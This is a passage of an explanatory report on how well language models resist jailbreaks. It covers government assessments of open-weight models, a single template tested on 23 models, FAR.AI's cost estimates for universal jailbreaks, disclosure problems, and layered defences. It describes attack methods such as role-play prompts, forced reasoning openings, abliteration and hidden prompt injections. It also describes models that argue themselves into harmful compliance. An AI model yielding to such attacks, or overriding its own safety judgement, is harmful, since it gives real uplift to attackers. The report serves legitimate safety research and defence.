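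GLM-5.2 was less capable at this work than the leading US models. On all 41 ExploitBench tasks, it reached 21.4% of the available milestones, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. But CAISI tested the US models with their providers' filters switched off, and ordinary customers cannot switch off those filters. A criminal choosing between the models would have to consider that the more capable US models may block work that GLM-5.2 will attempt.

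GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models, both with and without a jailbreak. It answered them less often than the other Chinese models did. Public jailbreaks often made its biology answers less detailed too, so the weakness was again mainly in which questions the model refused. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so its results don't show how much the answers would actually have helped.

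SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found even fewer refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber work or dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. The biology result is starker than CAISI's, perhaps because a dual-use task gives a model less reason to refuse than a question chosen for its sensitivity. Refusals like Claude's also make ability hard to measure, because a model that refuses most of a test scores low regardless of what it could have done.

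The same gap appeared in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to release its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's report two weeks earlier gave GLM-5.2 a slightly lower score, so differences of two or three points on this test mean little.

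The institutes also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but the absence of refusals still matters more when a model can sometimes complete the attack.

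UK AISI and CAISI report no jailbreak tests in their assessment of Kimi K3. The assessment is evidence about the model's coverage, but the test of one template on 23 models is better evidence about its robustness.

### Attackers who go beyond public jailbreaks

A fixed list of public jailbreaks is a mild test because developers can train models against them. CAISI's prompt injection tests give some idea of what a more persistent attacker might achieve. When CAISI hid 31 public attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, none took control of GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly wrote new attacks and tested them on the model. GLM-5.2 resisted more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. CAISI did not run a similar search for jailbreaks, so its jailbreak results are weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker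 who adapts to it.

Anthropic tried stronger attacks on the next version, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the unmodified model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. But a deceptive role-play prompt succeeded in 64% of cases, and forcing the opening of the model's reasoning succeeded in 92%. After abliteration, the model's refusal rate was 6%.

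Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous, but its result for forced openings is believable because FAR.AI had obtained high success rates with the same class of attack on GLM-4.7. The figures do not show that Z.ai's safeguards got worse between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, since Anthropic and CAISI used different attacks and requests, and a model that resists the best of 30 public jailbreaks can still be easy to break in other ways.

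GLM-5.3 also has its predecessor's gap in coverage. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it refused none of the offensive tasks and completed three of the scenarios at least once. Z.ai had delayed the release by two weeks for extra safety testing.

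Some criminals apparently also found GLM-5.2 easy to misuse. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy the model is to jailbreak for hacking. Despite the apparent contradiction, this could be consistent with CAISI's results, because the hackers may have had jailbreaks that were not among CAISI's 30, or they may have called it a jailbreak when they left out the malicious purpose. Forum talk is also weak evidence, because nobody there measures success rates.

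### Bare models and defended services

CAISI tested the Chinese and US models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 and ran them on its own servers without filters. It accessed the US models through their providers' services. For the refusal and jailbreak tests, it left those providers' filters on, including classifiers for particular subjects. Both groups of models still had their trained refusals.

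CAISI chose these conditions to match what a user would face with each model. They suit a study of misuse, but not a comparison of how well Z.ai and Anthropic train their models to refuse. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services might give different results.

Provider filters can account for nearly all the refusals that a tester records. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of cyber tasks with both defensive and offensive uses, counted filter refusals separately from those the model wrote. Of 5,614 refusals by closed models, 5,586 (99.5%) came from a filter or from the provider switching to a different model, and the models themselves wrote the other 28. The test therefore measured the providers' filters almost exclusively. The models might also have refused the requests that the filters blocked, but they had no chance to do so.

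Those filters greatly reduced the completion of risky tasks but did not always prevent it. At one of the thresholds that *CyberDualEval* uses to separate safe tasks from risky ones, three open-weight models completed between 59.3% and 63.6% of the risky tasks. Five of the seven closed models completed none, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 21.6% and GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41.4%. The five models that completed no risky tasks also refused every task that asked for a working demonstration of a flaw, including 157 of the 587 tasks that the test classed as safe.

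CAISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as bare weights, so GLM-5.2's apparent advantage over the other two, if it is more than chance, must come from the models themselves. FAR.AI also found DeepSeek's weakness through DeepSeek's own service, so it does not depend on using bare weights.

One of the four US models in CAISI's 2025 comparison, GPT-OSS, is open-weight, and Ticong reports that CAISI ran downloaded models locally. If the 8% is a simple average over all four, GPT-OSS answered at most 32% of the requests, and that only if the other three answered none, compared with 94% for R1-0528. In that case, most of the gap between these two open-weight models would come from how their developers trained them, with no filter involved.

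For newer models, CAISI could test how much of the US models' advantage comes from the models themselves and how much from their outer filters. To measure the full ability of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it had access to versions with those filters switched off. It could send the same 30 requests and 30 jailbreaks to those versions.

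## One jailbreak template tested on 23 models

CAISI gave each model whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it, so two models' scores could come from different attacks. In results published in 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS Research, instead used one jailbreak template on 23 models from seven developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok. A template is a fixed text with a slot for the harmful request and, like a prefix, doesn't change the request's wording. Barton-Cooper has not published the template, which combines techniques that other researchers had already documented.

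### Design and scoring

Barton-Cooper sent each model the 179 ClearHarm requests that Struppek and colleagues had used to test forced answer openings, once plainly and once inside the template. He ran nineteen models both with reasoning off (or at the lowest setting the provider allowed) and with reasoning set to high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick ran only without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Grok 4 only with it.

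The judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied. Only a score of exactly 1 counted as a success. A model with a success rate of 0% may therefore still have given partial help. The threshold also means that longer, more detailed answers can raise a model's success rate even if the model refuses just as often.

The test used a single run and a single judge. To guard against judging errors, Barton-Cooper had a coding agent check that every model and setting with any successes had at least one answer that was clearly a full jailbreak. This check supports the claim that the template worked on those models, but it doesn't confirm the exact success rates. It also couldn't find harmful answers that the judge missed from models with no successes.

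### From no successes to nearly all

With the template, nine models gave fully harmful answers to 84% to 100% of the requests. The rate was close to 100% for all the DeepSeek models, consistent with the earlier tests by Yildirim and FAR.AI. Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 gave no fully harmful answers.

| Model, with the template | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
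| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 100% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | about 20% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. The highest rate p that is still compatible with no successes in 179 independent requests, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

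(1 − p)^179 = 0.025,

which gives a p of about 2%. For the 29 cyber requests alone, the same calculation gives about 12%. An attacker who can make hundreds of tries could still exploit a rate of 2%. These limits also apply only to this template. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 4.5% on a different jailbreak test.

Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the plain requests but none of the same requests inside the template. Its answers nearly always included a note that the information was public knowledge. A change of 15 requests in one direction and none in the other is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yildirim's prefix had a similar effect on Haiku 4.5. For Opus 4.6, however, the cause could be either the model or Anthropic's filters, which blocked about half of the requests.

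Across all runs, the template succeeded more often on cyber requests (47%) than on others (37%). The gap was widest in Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 57 percentage points, so a single overall rate would hide how weak that model's protection was on that subject. Without reasoning, it answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests.

Barton-Cooper also removed parts of the template one at a time and tested the shortened versions on some of the older models, without reasoning. Removing one part lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still answered 47% of requests. Removing another part made no difference on any model. Models can therefore fail against the same template for different reasons, and a defence that works for one may not work for another.

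### Newer models from the same developers

Anthropic's models changed the most, from 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to zero for its three successors. Barton-Cooper credits better training and outside filters. Training probably explains most of Haiku 4.5's result, because the model returned no blocked responses. Anthropic released Haiku under less strict safety measures than Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, according to its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025). The system card dates from October 2025, about a month after Barton-Cooper wrote the template, so Anthropic had little time to train the model against it.

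According to the system card, Haiku 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.4% of plain harmful requests in Anthropic's own tests, but it occasionally gave high-level information about biological and radiological weapons, apparently because it assumed an academic purpose. Answers like these would probably fall short of the maximum score, so the strict threshold would leave them out of Barton-Cooper's results.

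Moonshot's improvement is the most informative, because Kimi K2.5 and K3 are both open-weight models. Without reasoning, the template's success rate fell from 99.4% on K2.5 to about 20% on K3. GLM-5.2 also resisted the template better than older open-weight models did, which agrees with CAISI's finding, but it still gave some fully harmful answers. Barton-Cooper attributes the weakness of open-weight models largely to their lack of outside filters. The lack of filters can't be the whole explanation, since K3 did much better than K2.5 and several closed Gemini models did badly.

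Google's progress was less even. With reasoning on, Gemini 3 and 3.1 resisted the template better than Gemini 2.5, but they were still far from safe. Meta's evaluation supports this, with an attack success rate of 51.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 4.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5. Meta competes with all three companies but had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic and OpenAI over Google. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted the template better than 3.1 Pro, though it still gave several fully harmful answers with reasoning off.

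A model's protection can change after its release, as Grok shows. When Barton-Cooper first tried the template between September and November 2025, Grok 4 was among the models it broke most reliably. In later tests, the Grok models were much more resistant, and their visible reasoning often mentioned a biological risk flag just before a refusal. He had not seen this flag before. SpaceXAI appears to have added safeguards to existing models as well as new ones, so a success rate for a hosted model is reliable only for the date of the test.

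Resistance to this template is weaker evidence of general progress in models released well after September 2025, because their developers could have trained them against this kind of text. Barton-Cooper had been reporting the template to developers since that month, and another person independently published a jailbreak that used similar techniques.

### When reasoning helps

Turning reasoning on made the template less successful on most models. Successes fell from 178 to 42 on Kimi K2.5 and from about 36 to none on K3. Barton-Cooper read the reasoning traces he could access, and in at least 86% of K3's, the model explicitly called the prompt a jailbreak attempt. Identifying the attempt while reasoning gives a model a clear reason to refuse before it starts its answer.

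The same process can also lead a model to comply. In the 42 cases where K2.5 still answered, it wrote about 2.5 times as much reasoning and used it to justify complying, for example by arguing that the information was already public. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this pattern self-jailbreak in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They found that a model often recognises a request as harmful early in its reasoning and then overrides that judgement. This happened in 93.7% of the unsafe DeepSeek-R1 answers they examined. In more than half of the cases across the five models they classified, the model decided that a warning would make the answer acceptable. In most of the rest, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent.

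Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in a simpler way. The available summaries of their reasoning suggest that the template had worked before the reasoning began, and that the models used the extra steps to plan a more detailed harmful answer. This could explain why the template's success rate on Flash rose from 92% to 99% with reasoning. The added detail may have raised some answers to the maximum score, even if the model was no more likely to comply. Publishing the rates at a lower threshold would show whether this happened. Grok 4 Fast also did worse with reasoning, but Barton-Cooper had no access to its traces.

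Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers began as successful jailbreaks and then broke down into endless repetition, which the judge scored as zero. This happened on about 2 requests without reasoning and 10 with it, so about 4.5 points of any fall in the model's success rate could come from broken text rather than more refusals.

Other studies have found different effects of reasoning. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, used an automated attacker that adapted its messages over several turns, and succeeded on 97 of 100 requests with Kimi K2 but only 42 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Young treats the two as the same model with reasoning off and on, but Moonshot released them separately, so their training could account for part of the difference. DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers, and its judgments agreed only moderately with those of a second judge.

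Several experiments on smaller open-weight models found the opposite. Mao and colleagues sent 2,000 harmful prompts to three Qwen3 models with reasoning off and on, a cleaner comparison because the parameters stayed the same. With reasoning on, harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14-billion model and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32-billion model. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also reports a lower safety rate for Qwen3-8B with reasoning (52.0%) than without (75.6%). *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) concludes from tests on open and closed models that reasoning makes models easier to jailbreak.

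Differences in training explain the results as a whole better than Young's suggestion that studies reporting harm from reasoning often use attacks designed to exploit it. That may be true of some studies, but Mao and colleagues used general jailbreaks. Reasoning had opposite effects on Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 under the same template, and Barton-Cooper suspects that Google had begun training its models to consider safety while they reason. FAR.AI's contrasting results for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1-0528 also fit the training explanation.

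Anyone who downloads K3 can turn off its reasoning, and without reasoning it failed on about 20% of requests. Its 0% failure rate with reasoning is therefore most relevant to services that don't let users turn it off. Barton-Cooper proposes that providers turn reasoning on automatically when a request looks suspicious. Keeping the reasoning hidden may matter too. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that longer reasoning helped small open-weight models resist some attacks, but made them less robust when the attacker could read it.

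### Blocked responses

Some providers returned an empty response instead of an answer or a refusal, which Barton-Cooper counted as a sign of filters around the model. With the template, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned empty responses to 114 of the 179 requests when reasoning was off and to all 179 when it was on. Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, which he tested without such filters, failed on almost every request.

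Meta confirms that it runs safeguards around Muse Spark 1.1 in its API, but withholds many of the details to avoid weakening them. Barton-Cooper suspects that one safeguard monitors the model's reasoning, because turning reasoning on raised the share of blocked requests from 64% to 100%. This is plausible, but a technical fault that returned empty text whenever reasoning was on would produce the same result. Sending harmless requests with the same settings would show whether the cause is a filter or a fault and, if it is a filter, how many legitimate questions it blocks.

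The difference between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark 1.1 is weak evidence of how much the filters contributed, because Meta had also changed the model. On a version of the StrongREJECT test, Meta measured an attack success rate of 0.5% for Muse Spark 1.1 with its outside safeguards removed, compared with 25.2% for Muse Spark 1.0. The new model might have refused most of the template's requests even without the filters.

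Blocked responses do not show what the model would have written, so they cannot settle this question. With reasoning on, Barton-Cooper's test provides no information about Muse Spark's trained refusals. With reasoning off, 65 requests received a response, and none of the responses was fully harmful. Even if those 65 requests were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate of fully harmful responses of up to about 5.5%. They probably were not a random sample, since a filter is most likely to let through the requests that look least dangerous.

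The share of blocked responses varied widely between providers:

| Models | Responses blocked |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1, reasoning off | about 82% of plain requests, 64% with the template |
| Muse Spark 1.1, reasoning on | all requests, with or without the template |
| Grok models | 30–41% of plain requests, none with the template |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | about half |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none |

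The template got every request past Grok's filter, but the newer Grok models still refused most of them. A tester who looked only at the final success rate would miss that the filter had failed completely. The template also got some requests past Muse Spark's filter when reasoning was off.

A provider may be using a filter even when no responses come back empty, because a filter can return a short apology that looks like the model's own refusal. With reasoning on, 115 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 179 responses were under 40 tokens. Barton-Cooper takes this as a possible sign that Google has started monitoring the model's reasoning, but a model that had learned to refuse briefly would produce the same pattern.

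### Reporting the template to developers

In September 2025, Barton-Cooper started reporting the template wherever he could. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), he emailed SpaceXAI that October at the address the company gives for problems with its models. He included screenshots of severely harmful answers, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Grok later resisted the template, which is the clearest sign that any developer acted, but SpaceXAI has not confirmed that it fixed this jailbreak or that his report contributed to the change.

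Few other developers offer a better way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

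OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must be admitted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can stop them from discussing even jailbreaks that the company has fixed. For cyber jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic runs a more open channel that requires no such agreement and lets researchers tell other affected developers. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that Anthropic treats cyber and weapons jailbreaks differently more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk.

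Secrecy causes particular problems when a template works on several developers' models. Under the usual agreements, it is unclear whether someone who reports the template to one company may warn the others. Without an agreement, the finder has to file a separate report with each developer. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* also describes this burden and introduces FLARE-AI, a reporting tool released in July 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that the tool sends reports to CERT/CC, an organisation that has coordinated fixes for software flaws between companies since 1988.

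Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to do the same for jailbreaks. It would grade each report by a public standard, notify all affected developers and governments at once, and let the finder publish after a limited delay. Both have a stake in the proposal because Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Still, the 23-model results support their case for shared reports, since the same text jailbroke models from several companies. Faster reporting would mainly help with hosted models, since developers cannot repair downloaded copies.

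## What it costs to find a universal jailbreak in four frontier models

A model that resists one template may still fail against another. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini and none for Claude or GPT.

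### How the search worked

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because providers often block widely shared texts. Some techniques frame the request, while others add text around it, change its form or send a fixed follow-up message, so the attacks include more than jailbreak prefixes. Of the more than 100 million valid combinations, a program assembled 1,000 at random and an experienced tester put together another 500.

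The 360 harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that are dangerous whatever the user's purpose, and the other half are less technical but openly harmful. The team wrote or selected the requests with the help of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Outside experts reviewed the technical half and disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where some requests could have legitimate uses. The four tested models, however, classified all but one of the requests as harmful or refused to classify them.

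Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested attacks in three stages within each domain. An attack had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. They call an attack universal if it passes the last stage in at least one domain. An attack that works on 75% of requests passes the first stage about 97% of the time, while one that works on 20% passes it about 6% of the time.

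GPT-5.4-mini graded each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an answer had to pass all three checks. Compared with 600 human labels, this method counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful answers as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the last stage. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. Missed successes are unlikely to explain the zero counts for Claude and GPT, because human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among 200 answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

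### Hundreds of universal jailbreaks or none

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

An expert's attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. Most of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, so someone with that expertise would hardly need to search. The expert's combinations were also more likely than random ones to work in three or more domains.

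All four models refused almost every request sent without a jailbreak. Over ten tries per request, Grok complied at least once with 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT with one each, and Claude with none. The models therefore differ mainly in whether they still refuse when attacked. Reasoning settings can't explain the difference, because Grok and Gemini ran at their highest setting throughout, while Claude and GPT ran at a medium setting in the first stage, which should have made them easier to break, if anything.

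Random and expert attacks exposed the same weak points. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of model (Grok or Gemini) and domain by the average success rate of each kind of attack. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a combination's two ranks and n is the number of combinations. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical. The result was 0.93, so a combination's two ranks typically differed by only about one place.

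A developer could therefore use a cheap random search to find where its safeguards are weakest, and expect skilled attackers to do better in the same places. But both searches used the same 67 techniques, so their agreement may not extend to weaknesses that other techniques would expose. Individual techniques were less consistent. Some raised success rates on both models in every domain, while others had mixed effects, as Yildirim's prefix did across eight agents.

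### From a success rate to a price

The figures of $58 and $278 are averages, which Timm and colleagues calculated by dividing what they spent by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This is the same as

cost per universal jailbreak = spending per attack tried ÷ share of attacks that are universal.

Random search succeeded with about one in 16 attacks on Grok and one in 56 on Gemini. The average costs per success imply that each attack cost about $3.65 on Grok and $5 on Gemini. Sampling error matters more for Gemini, which had only 18 successes. Its true success rate could plausibly be between 1.1% and 2.8%, which would put the average cost per success between about $180 and $440.

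None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded against Claude or GPT, so a cost per success can't be calculated, but the result still limits how common universal jailbreaks can be. The same kind of calculation as for the single template gives an upper limit of about 0.3%, or one in 333, at a one-sided 95% confidence level. The two-sided intervals that Timm and colleagues use for their counts give a limit of about 0.4%.

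An upper limit on the success rate gives a lower limit on the average cost. If only one attack in 333 worked and each cost $5 to try, as on Gemini, finding a working attack would cost about $1,700 on average. The published lower limit of $14,200 is more than eight times as high and would mean spending about $43 per attack.

The higher figure comes from a more detailed model of an attacker who tests each attack on eight requests and then runs the promising ones on 103. Timm and colleagues chose 103 because it is enough to distinguish an attack that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker attack and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger one. The expected cost is

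c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × R,

where c is the price of one request, s is the average chance that an attack passes the first test, N is the number of attacks and W is the expected number that would pass both tests. R raises the cost when many of the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because an attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find. If no attack succeeds, the team sets W to 3, which again gives one success in 333.

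Testing each attack on eight requests first cut the estimated cost for Grok from $719–954 to $102–206 in the four domains where the search succeeded. The lower limit for Claude and GPT is $14,200 with or without this test, so it appears to include the cost of running all 103 requests for every attack. An attack that fails the first test uses only eight requests, so the limit for an attacker who tests this way could be about 13 times lower, close to the result of the simpler calculation. The cost gap between Grok and the two strongest models might then be 20- or 30-fold instead of more than a hundredfold, but their order would stay the same.

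Timm and colleagues also write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. The calculation supports a claim only about average spending, because some attackers will find a jailbreak early by luck. If one attack in 333 worked, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of finding one within 35 tries. Many universal jailbreaks could exist even though a sample of 1,000 combinations contained none, since 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000.

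These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### Differences between domains

The next table shows the estimated cost of finding a first universal jailbreak in each domain. It also shows how often the provider blocked plain requests before the model generated anything, averaged over the two sets of requests.

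| Domain | Grok 4.5, requests blocked | Grok 4.5, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Biological | 82% | none found | 99% | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model, most likely because the providers' filters outside the model blocked most requests there. Blocking only some requests seems to have helped much less, since Grok's filter stopped 39% of chemistry requests and a universal jailbreak for Grok was still cheapest to find in chemistry.

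Anthropic's filters blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5, so the result for Claude is evidence about the whole service but only weak evidence about the model's own refusals. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because its provider blocked about 90% of plain requests in biology and 88% in cyber, but only 1% to 11% in the other three domains. The search still found no universal jailbreaks in those three domains, so the model's trained refusals or monitors that check its answers must have stopped the attacks there.

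Comparing Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3 also suggests that SpaceXAI concentrated its protections on biology. Expert attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. Grok 4.5 had a higher limit on answer length in the test, but this probably made little difference, because the lower limit cut off fewer than 0.1% of Grok 4.3's answers. In the test of one template on 23 models, Grok had also mentioned a biological risk flag in its reasoning before refusals.

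FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gets some of these differences wrong. The average cost of an attack on Grok that is universal in at least one domain is $58, but the summary describes this as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. Neither search found a universal attack for biology. The summary also calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, at $24, although the table shows it as the most expensive one to attack. The $24 is probably a simple average that counts every near-copy as a separate success, while the table's estimates allow for near-copies. The choice of method can reverse the order of the domains, but it doesn't affect the order of the models.

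### Expert hours and attacks that adapt

Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks in the search. They left out methods that repeatedly revise an attack in response to the target's answers because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-protected models. The search is therefore least informative about Claude and GPT.

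The UK AI Security Institute instead measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and they can change their approach as they learn. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort, and required a new jailbreak.

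UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. It also sets a stricter standard for a jailbreak than FAR.AI does, requiring answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Expert time is an imperfect measure because it depends on who is attacking, what they already know and how much they can see of the safeguards. With only one result for each model, it is also hard to tell whether a longer time reflects a stronger defence or bad luck, although luck alone is unlikely to explain a 40-fold difference.

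The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak among its 1,500 attacks. The Decoder reports that UK AISI needed six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterwards. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $3,000, much less than FAR.AI's published lower limit for the strongest models.

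According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, which ordinary attackers can't do. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero in FAR.AI's search is good evidence that common fixed attacks rarely work on it, but it doesn't show that the model is hard for a skilled attacker to break.

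Automated attacks that adapt can also succeed where fixed ones fail. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises of the request almost never worked, while the strongest adaptive search broke Opus 4.8 on more than 11% of requests. This is compatible with FAR.AI having found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8, because an attacker can reach that rate by finding a different attack for each request.

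Adaptation can also change how models rank. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's test of 15 closed models, which compared single-message attacks with attacks that developed over several turns. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%, and the rates for Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest rate over several turns, about 8%.

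### A minimum standard and layered defences

Timm and colleagues published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Under this standard, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of these fixed attacks can reliably obtain usable help in the five domains. A model that fails the standard is open to attacks that competitors already stop, though passing does not show that a model is secure. The results for Claude and GPT support the claim that developers can meet this standard with existing methods.

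The standard gives no credit for answering legitimate questions, so a provider could meet it by blocking every question about chemistry. Fable 5's filters blocked all of the plain harmful requests, but the ranking does not measure how many harmless ones they would also block. Adding legitimate questions from the same domains to the test would measure this.

Timm and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the same disguised text fools both, the second adds nothing. The safeguards should therefore detect harm in different ways:

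- **Filters on requests and answers** can catch known attacks and plainly harmful text. They should also recognise common forms of disguise and read the whole conversation, since a user can spread a harmful request over several messages.
- **Monitors of the model's reasoning** can detect harmful content even if the final answer is disguised.
- **Monitors of the model's internal activity** look for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. They can be harder to fool than text filters because they depend on what the model is computing as well as on the words.
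- **Training on the order of instructions** teaches the model that a user can't switch off the developer's safety rules.

They also advise developers to test combinations of jailbreak techniques, since a model that resists each technique alone may fail against several together.

GPT-5.6 Sol has most of these layers. When a monitor of the model's internal activity raises an alarm, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. Two more classifiers read the conversation. A quick one identifies risky subjects, and a slower one judges the content. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek prohibited help. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of biological cases and 80.6% of cyber cases.

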